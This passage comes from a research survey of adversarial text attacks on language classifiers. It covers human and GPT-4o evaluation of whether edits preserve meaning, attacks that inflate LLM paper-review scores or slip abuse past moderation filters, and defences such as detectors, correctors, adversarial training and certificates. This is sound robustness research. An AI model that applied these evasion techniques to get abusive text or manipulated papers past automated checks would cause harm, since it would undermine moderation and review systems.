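A language model can give a label to an edited text directly, which avoids the need for a distance. Guo, Zhong and colleagues used GPT-4o in this way to assess LBA. Their consistency rate is the share of edited texts to which GPT-4o gives the original label. If $X_{\text{adv}}$ is the set of edited texts, $y$ the correct label of each original and $J$ the judge's answer, then

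$$\text{CR}=\frac{1}{|X_{\text{adv}}|}\sum_{x' \in X_{\text{adv}}}\mathbf{1}[J(x')=y].$$

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The fully understood rate is the share of edited texts that GPT-4o marks as fully understood. The first measure approximates validity, while the fully understood rate is closer to naturalness. In a separate test, ten volunteers labelled 50 of LBA's edited texts from each of two datasets.

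| Dataset | GPT-4o's accuracy on originals | Consistency rate | Fully understood rate | Volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 91.5% | 66.20% | 38.03% | 70.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 89.4% | 87.43% | 15.51% | Not tested |
| Yelp reviews | 98.4% | 94.67% | 32.41% | Not tested |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 93.3% | 91.88% | 67.95% | 90.6% |

GPT-4o's accuracy on the original texts is the baseline for the consistency rate. On AG News the two differ by only two points, so LBA's edits seem to have left the topic clear. On short film reviews they differ by 25 points, which suggests many edits changed the opinion or made it ambiguous.

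GPT-4o's consistency rates were within 4.2 points of the volunteers' accuracy for LBA and four earlier attacks on two datasets. On each dataset, LBA ranked first and the same older attack ranked last by both measures, but some of the order in between differed. The similar averages are encouraging, but they could hide many disagreements about individual texts. The comparison didn't test agreement at that level, since GPT-4o judged edits made with fewer queries to the victim model than the ones the volunteers saw.

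The fully understood rate is harder to interpret because the results don't include it for unedited news. GPT-4o rated only 15.51% of the edited news items as fully understood, even though it gave most of them the right topic. This low figure might reflect the edits, the brevity of news summaries or the wording of the question. The rate is still useful for comparing attacks on the same dataset, and LBA had the highest rate of the five attacks on all four datasets.

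Adversarial edits can also mislead the judge. In the same study, edits misled a small model of the GPT-4o family on 71.68% of short film reviews. When a judge gives an edited text a new label, either the meaning has changed or the edit has misled the judge as well. The volunteers' results suggest that the second explanation was uncommon for edits aimed at BERT, but an attacker who knew which model would judge the text could target that model too.

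Lin and colleagues tested small edits on language models that score scientific papers. They added typos or changed the punctuation, words or style in places the model had drawn on for its review, and searched for the version with the highest total score. The total rose by at least one point for 71% to 92% of papers, depending on the attack and the model. With typos, GPT-4o's total across eight criteria rose by 4.41 points on average.

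These figures probably overstate the effect of the edits. The attacks tried between 25 and 69 versions on average and kept the best, and a model's scores can vary even when the text stays the same. It is also harder to grade a paper consistently than to decide consistently whether a film review is positive. A fair control would score the unedited paper as many times and keep its highest total.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may judge edits better. A study that relies on a newer model still needs to compare the model's judgments with people's on the same texts, including some unedited ones.

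## What human readers notice

The most direct way to test whether people notice an edit is to show them the edited text. In many studies, readers only label the text. A correct label suggests that the reader understood the text, but not that they failed to notice the edit.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) makes a similar distinction between attacks with edits meant to be hard to see and attacks with edits meant to keep the meaning. Researchers have to know which kind they are testing before they write the questions for human readers.

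### How a reader study works

The questionnaire that Dyrmishi and colleagues used in 2023 combines four kinds of task:

| Task | What the reader sees | What it measures | Useful baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the text | One text | Validity | Labels for unaltered texts |
| Say whether a computer altered it | One text | Naturalness | Suspicion of unaltered texts |
| Pick the altered words | One text | Whether the reader can find the edit | Words picked at random |
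| Compare it with the original | Both texts | Whether the meaning survived | Pairs with a harmless edit |

An edit can pass one of these tests and fail another. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review raises no suspicion but changes the correct label, while "mooP" looks suspicious but leaves the label intact. When A2T changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news item, the topic stayed the same and the sentence still read well, so a reader would need the original to spot the wrong day. Few real readers have the original, so comparing the two versions gives little evidence of whether anyone would have noticed the edit.

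Asking readers to pick out the words they think were changed tests whether the edits caused their suspicion. A clumsy phrase in the original may lead a reader to call an edited text altered, even if they didn't notice the edits.

Studies need a baseline because people also misjudge unaltered texts. Suppose readers label 80% of edited reviews correctly. The edits did little harm if readers label 82% of unaltered reviews correctly, and a lot if they label 98% correctly. No reader should judge both versions of a text separately, since seeing the first would influence their answer to the second. Dyrmishi and colleagues avoided this by taking their unaltered texts from a different set of reviews.

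### Label tests of HotFlip and TextGrad

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip's character edits with 600 news items, 150 from each class, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. They edited half of the items, and the classifier then mislabelled all of the edited ones. At least three crowd workers labelled each of the 600 items. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the edited ones.

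The drop of 1.78 points is about one extra mistake in every 56 items. Workers mislabeled one in seven edited items, but they mislabeled clean items almost as often, so the edits explain few of those mistakes. This is good evidence that readers could still tell what the news was about. However, the workers gave only a label, and nobody asked them whether they had noticed the edits. Most of them probably had, because the attack could not turn a word into another known word and so left misspellings.

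The workers in this study saw character edits, and each item had at least three workers. Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey of earlier studies wrongly lists it as a test of a word-based attack with three participants.

TextGrad did much worse. Hou and colleagues report in the appendix to the TextGrad paper that 43.5% of its edits were valid. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite the paper as saying that 56.5% of TextGrad's attacks change the meaning of the sentence, but this is misleading, because 56.5% is evidently just the share of edits that were not valid.

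Hou and colleagues took 100 film-review sentences that both TextGrad and BAE had attacked successfully, and shuffled the edited versions together. Annotators labelled each version positive or negative, and an edit counted as valid when the annotator's label matched the original. This happened 39.75% of the time for BAE, even less often than for TextGrad.

The 56.5% figure is the share of answers that did not match the original label, not a measure of how often the meaning changed. The test included no unaltered sentences, so some of the mismatches may be mistakes that the annotators would have made anyway. They also had to choose between two labels, so a sentence that had become nonsense would produce a mismatch about half of the time. The figure can also leave out changes in meaning, because a sentence can change its meaning and keep its label.

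The result is still bad for TextGrad. Random guessing would have matched the original label 50% of the time, so readers could recover very little of the original opinion from the edited sentences. The sample may be worse than average, because it contains only sentences on which both attacks succeeded.

### Nine word-level attacks and 378 readers

In a much larger study, Dyrmishi and colleagues used nine word-replacement attacks against classifiers for long film reviews from IMDB, short ones from Rotten Tomatoes, and Yelp reviews. The classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT.

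Of the 378 adults who took part, 200 came from the paid research panel Prolific and the rest from LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels. Each participant judged five edited and five unaltered texts without knowing which was which. They then looked for the altered words in four more edited texts, and afterward compared those four with their originals.

| | Edited texts | Unaltered texts |
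|---|---|---|
| Readers gave the correct label | 71.86% | 88.78% |
| Readers suspected a computer had altered the text | 60.33% | 21.43% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 2.60 | 3.44 |

Readers mislabelled some unaltered texts too, so the edits account for a drop of about 17 percentage points in correct labels. As a rough estimate, about 22% of the edits reversed the opinion, assuming that each edit either left it unchanged or reversed it completely, and that readers made mistakes equally often in both cases.

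About 74% of the texts that readers suspected really had been edited, but this share is high partly because half of the texts in this part of the questionnaire were edited. If only one text in 100 were edited and readers were just as suspicious, the share would fall to about 3%. The participants had also read a description of computer-altered text at the start, which probably made them more watchful than people normally are.

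When readers suspected a text had been altered, they found 45.28% of the altered words. They weren't asked to look for altered words in texts they believed were human. Counting those texts as complete misses lowers the share to roughly 27%, so the paper's claim that people can detect almost half of the altered words is too broad.

When told how many words had been altered, readers found 52.38% of the altered words. This task covered every edited text. If six words in a 20-word review are altered, a reader who picks six words at random will find 30% of the altered ones on average. Given the mix of edit sizes in this study, readers would have found about 23% by guessing, so they did a little more than twice as well as chance.

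The attacks differed greatly:

| Attack | Original label | Suspected | Altered words found, number given | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 2.07 |
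| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% | 1.70 |

BAE and CLARE were among the least suspicious attacks, but readers gave the original label to only 55.4% of their texts, barely better than guessing. The attacks produced fairly natural reviews that often expressed a different opinion from the original. With Kuleshov's attack, readers usually understood the original opinion but also found about two-thirds of the altered words. BAE would therefore rank well above Kuleshov's attack in a study that asked only about naturalness, and well below it in one that asked only for labels.

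Readers were more suspicious of edited texts that they found less clear. They suspected 86.8% of the edited texts that they gave the lowest clarity rating, but only 25.5% of those that they rated very clear. They also suspected 21.43% of unaltered texts, so an edit that leaves a review very clear seems to attract little extra suspicion.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers considered texts with more altered words more suspicious and less clear, but that edit size had no effect on validity. The second finding conflicts with the comparison in the previous section, where the amount of editing tracked human judgments of validity better than three other measures did. Large differences between the nine attacks may have hidden the effect of size in their study.

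### Whether grammar errors raise suspicion

Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that perceived grammar errors do not make a text seem less natural. They write that readers reported errors more often in texts they thought were original (73.0%) than in texts they thought had been altered (44.6%). The printed questionnaire suggests that this surprising result is wrong.

The questionnaire asked, "Does the text respect grammar rules?" A "yes" therefore means that the reader saw no errors. The paper gives the share of edited texts that readers called computer-altered after each answer:

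| Does the text respect grammar rules? | Share called computer-altered |
|---|---|
| Yes | 44.6% |
| Not sure | 63.6% |
| No | 73.0% |

On this reading, texts with apparent errors were much more suspicious than texts without them, which reverses the paper's conclusion.

Other odd results in the paper point to the same mistake. When readers saw edited texts alone, CLARE had the highest reported rate of grammar errors (53.8%) and BERT-Attack the lowest (23.7%). The two swapped places when readers compared the texts with their originals, with BERT-Attack having the highest rate of added errors (55.4%) and CLARE the lowest (16.4%). Readers also seemed to see fewer errors in heavily edited texts, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found more.

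All of this would make sense if the analysis had counted "yes, it respects the rules" as "yes, it has errors". The 38.9% of edited texts that supposedly contained errors would then be the share that readers considered grammatical. Dyrmishi and colleagues published the participants' answers, so other researchers could check this. Until someone does, the study shouldn't count as evidence that readers don't penalize grammar errors.

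### What the study leaves out

Dyrmishi and colleagues used only English reviews of at most 50 words, and readers may react differently to longer or more formal writing. They tested only word replacements, leaving out character edits because they considered those easy to detect and correct. They also left out HotFlip because it didn't work with recent BERT-based models, so they tested no gradient-guided attack.

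The researchers also chose texts to cover a wide range of edit sizes, up to 40% of the words. In the part about labels and suspicion, more than 60% of the judgments of edited texts were about reviews with over a fifth of their words changed. The averages are therefore weak evidence about attacks that change one or two words.

Their survey of 16 earlier papers found that researchers had rarely asked these questions. Three had no human evaluation. Only one, on TextBugger, included a task in which readers looked for altered words, with 297 participants.

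### Why synonym attacks change the meaning

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) helps explain these results, although it checked the edits with software instead of readers. It examined PWWS, a query-based attack that takes replacements from WordNet. Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in news items, only 20.2% were replaced with synonyms in the right sense.

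Another 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", which fits a travel agent's advice but not a review that says "I highly recommend it". Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

Attacks that use embeddings or language models start from even less promising lists. Chiang and Lee sorted the top 30 candidates for each word, with these average numbers:

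| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Opposite | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

TextGrad builds its candidate lists with the original word visible, as in the last row, but then removes opposites and some other unsuitable words. The gradient-guided search is limited to the words on the list, so better optimisation won't help if the list contains no good replacement.

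The few opposites may have a disproportionate effect, because an attack searching for the most damaging swap is likely to pick one when it is available. An average of 0.09 means that about one list in 11 contains an opposite. The reader study is consistent with this explanation. Readers gave the original label to 55% to 71% of texts altered by BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack, which take candidates from masked language models. They did so for about 85% of texts altered by TextFooler and FGA, which use counter-fitted embeddings that push opposites apart.

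Chiang and Lee treat nearly every replacement outside WordNet's synonyms as invalid, which is too strict for judging whether an edit changes a text's label. Replacing "camel" with "animal" loses detail but may not change the label. Little more than one in 30 words on TextFooler's lists is a synonym, yet readers still recognised the opinion in most of its texts. Many of the replacements that weren't synonyms must have been close enough in meaning or unimportant to the opinion.

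The filters that attacks rely on can miss changes in meaning and grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee found that sentence-embedding similarity was about the same whether they replaced words with synonyms or antonyms. When they put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 news items, the grammar checker LanguageTool flagged an average of 0.97 errors per item.

### What reviewers rejected for AdvGLUE

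In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) reviewed the output of several attacks to build AdvGLUE, a robustness test for language models. Crowd workers qualified by labelling at least 85% of a batch of unaltered examples correctly. Five of them then labelled each edited text, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if at least four gave the original label.

"Adversarial GLUE" reports that around 90% of adversarial examples either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators. That figure is too high because it includes examples that software removed before any annotator saw them. The software removed 60% to 80% of all examples, mostly because the edits failed to mislead two other models or changed more than 15% of the words, and neither problem makes an edit invalid.

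Of the texts that reached annotators, about 30% to 40% were rejected because the annotators disagreed, and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed. The human review therefore suggests that 50% to 70% of these texts were invalid or ambiguous. If software first removed 70 of 100 examples, people would then reject about 18 of the remaining 30, leaving 12.

Even that range may not apply to the attacks' usual output. An edit that changes the correct answer should change the answers of several models, so requiring edits to mislead all three models may have favored such edits. The 15% limit on changed words should have had the opposite effect.

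The workers' agreement with each other is also informative. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance: 0 means no more than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. These are the values before the human review removed any texts:

| Attack | Main kind of edit | Film reviews (SST-2) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Typos | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
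| TextFooler | Words | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| CompAttack | Mixture | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| T3 | Words, with a fixed parse tree | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| SCPN | Sentence structure | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Readers agreed much more about texts with typos than about other altered texts, which supports HotFlip's finding of a small drop in human accuracy. T3 and CompAttack, which have access to the victim model's weights, produced texts about as ambiguous as those from query-based word attacks. Agreement was poor for every attack on QNLI, where readers decide whether a sentence answers a question. It was only 0.16 even for TextBugger, so the task was probably hard.

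### Typos, paraphrases and ordinary edits since 2025

Human checks in recent studies are more specific. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) adds typos based on keyboard layout at three levels of severity. Its human check covers meaning, key information, readability and whether the typos look real. Realism is worth checking separately because a reader can understand "mooP" easily and still doubt that anyone would type it by accident.

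*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) tests rewritten versions of false personal accounts. The study gave 244 people a summary of an event and a statement based on it, and asked how realistic the statement was given the summary. Participants judged the rewritten statements to be as realistic as the originals. This is fairly good evidence that the rewriting kept to the story, and the originals are a proper baseline. The study did not ask participants whether a computer had altered the text.

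Lin and colleagues tested whether people experienced in academic writing could identify attacked papers and then locate the edits. Synonym swaps were hard to spot even when readers knew about the attack. Lin and colleagues add that readers who hadn't been warned could easily mistake punctuation edits for typos. A few changed words are presumably harder to find in a paper than in a 50-word review, so these results don't contradict the high rates of suspicion in the earlier study.

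For comparison, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) examines edits that people made to reading passages for ordinary reasons, such as copy-editing, and that happened to make a model answer wrongly. Annotators judged 86% of 210 such examples valid, meaning that people could still find the correct answer. Two annotators checked each example, and a third settled disagreements. The tasks differ, but the result shows that a model can fail on edited text even when no one has searched for the most damaging edit, and that most of these failures are real mistakes by the model.

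### Whether an edit has to go unnoticed

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that many real attackers don't care whether people notice their edits. Someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and be understood. A visible misspelling doesn't interfere with either aim, but an obscure synonym may ruin the message. In one of the paper's examples, PWWS changed "place" to "topographic" and "toaster" to "wassailer" in a rude sentence.

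They therefore rank misleading the filter, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries as an attacker's main goals, ahead of making small changes and writing well.

To imitate real attackers, they built ROCKET, which adds random typos and harmless filler words. For abusive posts, which averaged about 14 words in one dataset, the filler was 180 copies of "peace". Three annotators then rated how well the harmful meaning had survived, from 0 to 2, in 100 texts for each attack and task:

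| Attack | Abusive posts | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 1.98 | 1.78 |
| DeepWordBug (lighter setting) | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| PWWS | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| TextFooler | 0.87 | 1.71 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.35 | 0.45 |

ROCKET's edits to those short posts had an average Levenshtein distance of 1,083, but almost all of the abuse remained, so distance was useless for measuring whether the attack had achieved its aim. Perplexity was no better, since it fell by 98%. The repetition is a simpler explanation for this drop than Chen and colleagues' suggestion that language models have seen a lot of informal writing, because after dozens of copies of "peace", the next one is easy to predict.

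Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) report in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* that readers recognised over 86% of harmful messages with deliberately visible edits, while automated moderation systems detected less than 1%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that a malicious text must also work on its human target. A phishing email with strange vocabulary may put its victim off, and a false news story about "Donald Hobo" will convince few people. They say that invalid or unnatural examples are not relevant threats. That claim is too strong for abusive text, because an insult with an obvious typo is still an insult. Later in the paper, they accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker and the system.

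Chen and colleagues similarly concede that spam and fake news get a better response when they are fluent and look natural. Their experiments also support the argument less well for spam. No attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of the texts in either spam dataset, so we learn little about what successful spam would look like.

Both groups agree that the harmful meaning has to survive the edits, but they disagree about how natural the text must sound. Naturalness matters much more when the attacker needs the reader's trust than when the reader only has to understand the message.

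### Which test suits which threat

| Situation | What the edit must achieve | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse that has to pass a filter | The target understands it | Readers label the text or restate its message |
| Phishing, fake reviews or false news | The reader believes it | Readers who have had no warning say whether they trust it |
| A text that a moderator or editor will check | The checker does not stop it | Checkers look for altered texts among many ordinary ones |
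| Hidden characters in a payment instruction | The displayed text looks normal | Readers compare both versions on a real screen |
| A robustness test with no attacker | The original label is still correct | Several readers label each text, and unclear cases are removed |

The tests for trust and for checking are the hardest to run properly. Telling people to look for altered text makes them more suspicious, and if half the texts in a study are edited, their suspicions will be correct far more often than in normal use. To reduce these problems, researchers can explain the study's purpose afterwards and mix a few edited texts with many unaltered ones.

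Most of the human evidence on gradient-guided attacks comes from asking people to label texts or answer questions about them. Readers identified news topics for HotFlip and opinions for TextGrad, and for T3 they answered questions or judged sentiment. HotFlip's result shows that an abuse filter could have trouble with character edits that people can still read, but not that an editor would miss those edits.

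## Spelling correctors, detectors and robust training

Developers can defend a classifier against adversarial edits in several ways, whether or not readers would notice the edits. A corrector rewrites a text before it reaches the classifier, and a detector flags texts that seem altered. Developers can also train the classifier on adversarial edits, or prove that certain edits cannot change its output.

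### Spelling correctors and their five rules

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested Charmer against two defences for a BERT classifier of short film reviews. The first, a typo corrector published by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton in 2019, predicts the intended words before the text reaches BERT. The second, published by Jones, Jia and colleagues in 2020, groups words into clusters and trains BERT on the clusters instead of the words. A typo has no effect if the misspelled word falls into the same cluster as the original.

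The original tests of both defences assumed that attackers follow five rules:

1. Change each word only once.
2. Keep its first character.
3. Keep its last character.
4. Leave words of fewer than four characters alone.
5. Use only lowercase English letters.

These rules are meant to keep every word recognisable, but real attacks often break them. "MooP" breaks two, because it changes the last letter and uses a capital. TextBugger's "f oolish" breaks the fifth by inserting a space. The table shows how often Charmer succeeded when it followed all the rules and when it could ignore some of them.

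| Rule that Charmer could ignore | Success against the typo corrector | Success against word clusters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Leave short words alone | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Change each word only once | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Keep the last character | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Keep the first character | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Use only lowercase English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

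The clusters stopped nearly every attack that followed all five rules, but Charmer's success rate rose from 0.96% to 98.09% when it ignored only the fifth. Against the typo corrector, Charmer succeeded 70.34% of the time even when it followed all five rules, compared with 96.65% against BERT with no defence.

Some of these successes may not be valid, because an attack that can change first letters can turn "good" into "food", which changes the review's meaning. This objection is weaker for the fifth rule, since a word with an extra space or a digit in it usually stays readable.

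Both defences also lowered BERT's accuracy on unedited reviews, from 92.43% to 88.53% with the corrector and 83.94% with the clusters. Without any of the rules, Charmer even needed slightly fewer edits with the corrector than with no defence, averaging 1.28 characters instead of 1.47, possibly because the corrector sometimes miscorrects a harmless typo into a real word with another meaning.

### Detectors that hide words

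An attack usually stops as soon as the model makes a mistake, so the model is often wrong by only a small margin. Hiding an altered word may restore the original answer, whereas hiding a word in ordinary text usually affects the model's output less. Several recent detectors use this difference to identify adversarial text.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, use the victim model's gradients to decide which words to hide. Their detector, GradMLMD, works as follows:

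1. It runs the victim model on the text and computes the gradient of the loss for the label that the model predicted.
2. It ranks the words by the size of the gradient at each word's embedding and keeps the top 30%.
3. It hides each of these words in turn, and a masked language model suggests three words to fill the gap.
4. It runs the victim model on each completed text and counts how often the label changes.

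If the label changes $c$ times, the text has $n$ words and the masked language model makes $k$ suggestions per gap, the score is

$$S = \frac{c}{nk}.$$

For a 40-word news item, the detector tests 12 words and 36 completed texts. If nine of those texts change the label, the score is 9/120, or 0.075. The detector flags the item if the score exceeds a threshold chosen using examples of known attacks.

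The ranking in step 2 is nearly the same as the one A2T uses to choose which words to attack, so gradients can also help a defender find altered words. Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on sets in which half the texts were edited. For a BERT news classifier, it correctly labelled 97.9% of texts as edited or unedited when the edits came from TextFooler, 95.9% for PWWS, 95.1% for TextBugger and 94.0% for DeepWordBug, which makes typos. On short film reviews, with edits from TextFooler, its accuracy was only 86.8%.

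The gradient mainly saves time. In most of the 48 settings that Zhang and colleagues tried, hiding every word gave about the same results as hiding only the top 30%. They also worked out, with hindsight, which words the detector could have skipped. On average, 86% of the words it skipped based on the gradient were in that group, but the group included at least 70% of all words, so choosing at random would have scored at least 70%.

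*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* gives a clearer test of the gradient's value. This detector hides up to 20 words, one at a time, and measures how far the embedding of the whole text moves each time. A small recurrent network, trained on edited and unedited texts, then uses the pattern of movements to classify the text as adversarial or not. The table compares the detector's average accuracy, over three datasets and two victim models, with words chosen by gradient and with words chosen at random.

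| Attack | Kind of edit | Words chosen by gradient | Words chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Words | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| TextFooler | Words | 89.4% | 78.3% |
| DeepWordBug | Typos | 92.9% | 83.4% |

Choosing which words to hide by gradient, rather than at random, added about ten points for each attack. Random choice worked fairly well because edited texts were about twice as sensitive as ordinary ones to hiding random words. BERT-Attack was the hardest to detect, perhaps because its replacements come from a masked language model and fit the sentence better.

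GPS also depends on being trained on the right kind of edit. After training on DeepWordBug's typos, it had an F1 score of 0.943 on new examples of the same attack but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack. (F1 combines the share of edited texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) If half the test texts were edited, flagging every text would score 0.667. But after training on TextFooler, GPS scored 0.915 on DeepWordBug.

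### Looking for out-of-place words

In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that gradients can mislead a defender. A large gradient marks a word that matters to the model's current answer. In an edited text, that may be an altered word, but in an unedited review it is often the word that expresses the opinion. Hiding several such words changes the answer and causes a false alarm.

Their detector therefore looks for words that seem out of place. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot which words in a sentence another model has replaced. The detector hides the five most suspicious tokens and runs the victim model on the text before and after. If $p$ and $p'$ are the model's confidence in its original answer before and after, the detector flags the text when

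$$(p - p')^2 > 0.09,$$

which means that the confidence has changed by more than 0.3.

In one news item, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's prediction changed from Sci/Tech to World, with a confidence of 0.54. After the detector hid the suspicious tokens, the classifier gave Sci/Tech a probability of 0.96. The probability of World therefore fell from 0.54 to at most 0.04, a squared change of at least 0.25, which is well above the threshold.

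The table shows the share of edited news items that three detectors caught when set to raise false alarms on 10% of ordinary items. GradMask hides the words with the largest gradients without filling the gaps. TF-adj is TextFooler with the stricter limits that Morris and colleagues introduced to make its edits acceptable to people.

| Detector | Uses the victim model's gradients | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
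|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | No | 69.5% | 66.2% | 23.0% | 31.4% |
| GradMask | Yes | 95.4% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| RTD-Guard | No | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |

RTD-Guard caught every TF-adj edit in this test, so an edit can satisfy limits based on human judgments and still be easy for software to detect. Perplexity caught fewer than a third of the same edits, which is further evidence that it is a poor measure of whether someone has altered a text.

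A false-alarm rate of 10% would be a serious problem because edited texts are usually rare. If one text in 100 were edited, only about one alarm in 11 would be correct. Zhu and colleagues tested only word replacements, so their results don't show how well the detector handles typos. The detector also needs a version of ELECTRA trained on the language of the text.

### Edits that cause false alarms

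None of the attacks in these tests were designed to evade the detector. Zhang and colleagues argue, but did not test, that an attacker who knew about GradMLMD would struggle to evade it, because the edited text would have to be ordinary enough to fit a masked language model's predictions.

The edits in *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) make a detector raise an alarm while the classifier still gives the right answer. A moderator who sees many such alarms may stop trusting the detector. The study covered three older detectors, which sorted between 55.5% and 94.1% of texts correctly when half were ordinary and half had been altered by the PWWS attack. They generally did best on news and worst on short film reviews.

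On texts edited to cause false alarms, the detectors' average accuracy fell by 20 to 71 points, depending on the detector and dataset. Retraining one detector on such texts barely helped, as its accuracy on new edited texts stayed below 17%.

Rusert found that a simple check worked better: making the final decision depend on the classifier's confidence, which ordinary attacks tend to lower and these edits do not. For one detector on news items, this raised accuracy on the misleading texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but the share of PWWS edits the detector caught fell from 96.8% to 88.9%.

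### Training on adversarial edits

Adversarial training adds edited texts to the training data, with their original labels. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this for their character-level news classifier, flipping 20% of the characters in each training text. They compared HotFlip's edits with character changes found without gradients and with noise added directly to the character embeddings.

| Added during training | Error on unedited news | HotFlip's success rate |
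|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Character changes found without gradients | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip's edits | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's edits gave the most protection and also reduced mistakes on unedited news by about 47 in 7,600 items. Noise probably helped less because it moves an embedding only a limited distance. The model learns to give stable answers near the original text, but an attacker replaces one character with another, which moves the embedding farther. Hou and colleagues likewise say that training on changes to embeddings does not protect models against strong text attacks.

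HotFlip still succeeded on more than two-thirds of texts after the most effective training. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the beam search used in the test attack, which is stronger than the faster method they used to make the training edits. They trained and tested only on replacements, so the result does not cover insertions or deletions.

Protection against one attack may not extend to others. Hou and colleagues trained a BERT classifier of short film reviews on TextFooler's edits and then tested it against six attacks:

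| Attack | Success after normal training | Success after training on TextFooler's edits |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.8% | 43.6% |
| BBA | 86.0% | 65.8% |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 81.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 86.4% | 76.4% |
| BAE | 86.6% | 77.5% |
| GBDA | 85.7% | 79.7% |

TextFooler's success rate fell by almost half, but the rates of four other attacks fell by only 6 to 12 points. All six attacks replace words, so the difference between word edits and typos cannot explain the gap. A developer who tested the model only against TextFooler would greatly overestimate how robust it had become.

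Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared training on typos with training on word replacements. They trained BERT on the same kind of reviews, using either Charmer, limited to one character edit per text, or TextGrad. They then attacked the models with one-character Charmer edits and with TextFooler.

| Training | Accuracy on unedited reviews | Charmer's success, one edit | TextFooler's success |
|---|---|---|---|
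| Normal | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| With Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| With TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training on typos did not protect against word replacements. Training on TextGrad's word replacements raised the success rate of character attacks by 3.32 points, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues interpret as harm to character-level robustness. The evidence for harm is weak because the result varied by 4.87 points across five training runs. A safer conclusion is that training with TextGrad gave no protection against typos.

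TextGrad's training also lowered accuracy on unedited reviews by more than 11 points. This may be partly because many of its edits are invalid, so training on them with the original labels could teach the model wrong answers.

### Proving that no edit works

A certificate goes further than a failed attack, because it proves that no edit within a budget changes the model's answer to a particular text. For a text $S$, a classifier $f$ and a budget of $k$ character edits, it has to establish that

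$$f(S') = f(S) \quad \text{for every } S' \text{ with } d(S, S') \le k,$$

where $d$ is the Levenshtein distance. A certificate does not show that the answer is correct, only that it stays the same.

The direct way to certify a model is to run it on every possible edited version of a text. Zhu and colleagues' BERT classifier processed 2,444 news items in 8.9 seconds, or about 275 per second. At that speed, checking the up to 19,000 versions of the Soweto sentence with one edit would take just over a minute. Two edits could take 15 days, and three could take about 800 years. A practical certificate for several edits therefore needs a mathematical method that avoids checking every version.

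No method can certify a text that has an adversarial edit within the budget. With one edit, Charmer misled the normally trained BERT on 64.02% of the reviews it had classified correctly, so at most 36% of those reviews can be certified against a one-character edit. With up to ten edits, Charmer succeeded on every review that a similar BERT model had classified correctly, so none of those can be certified against ten edits. Training with Charmer raises the limit for one edit to about 80%.

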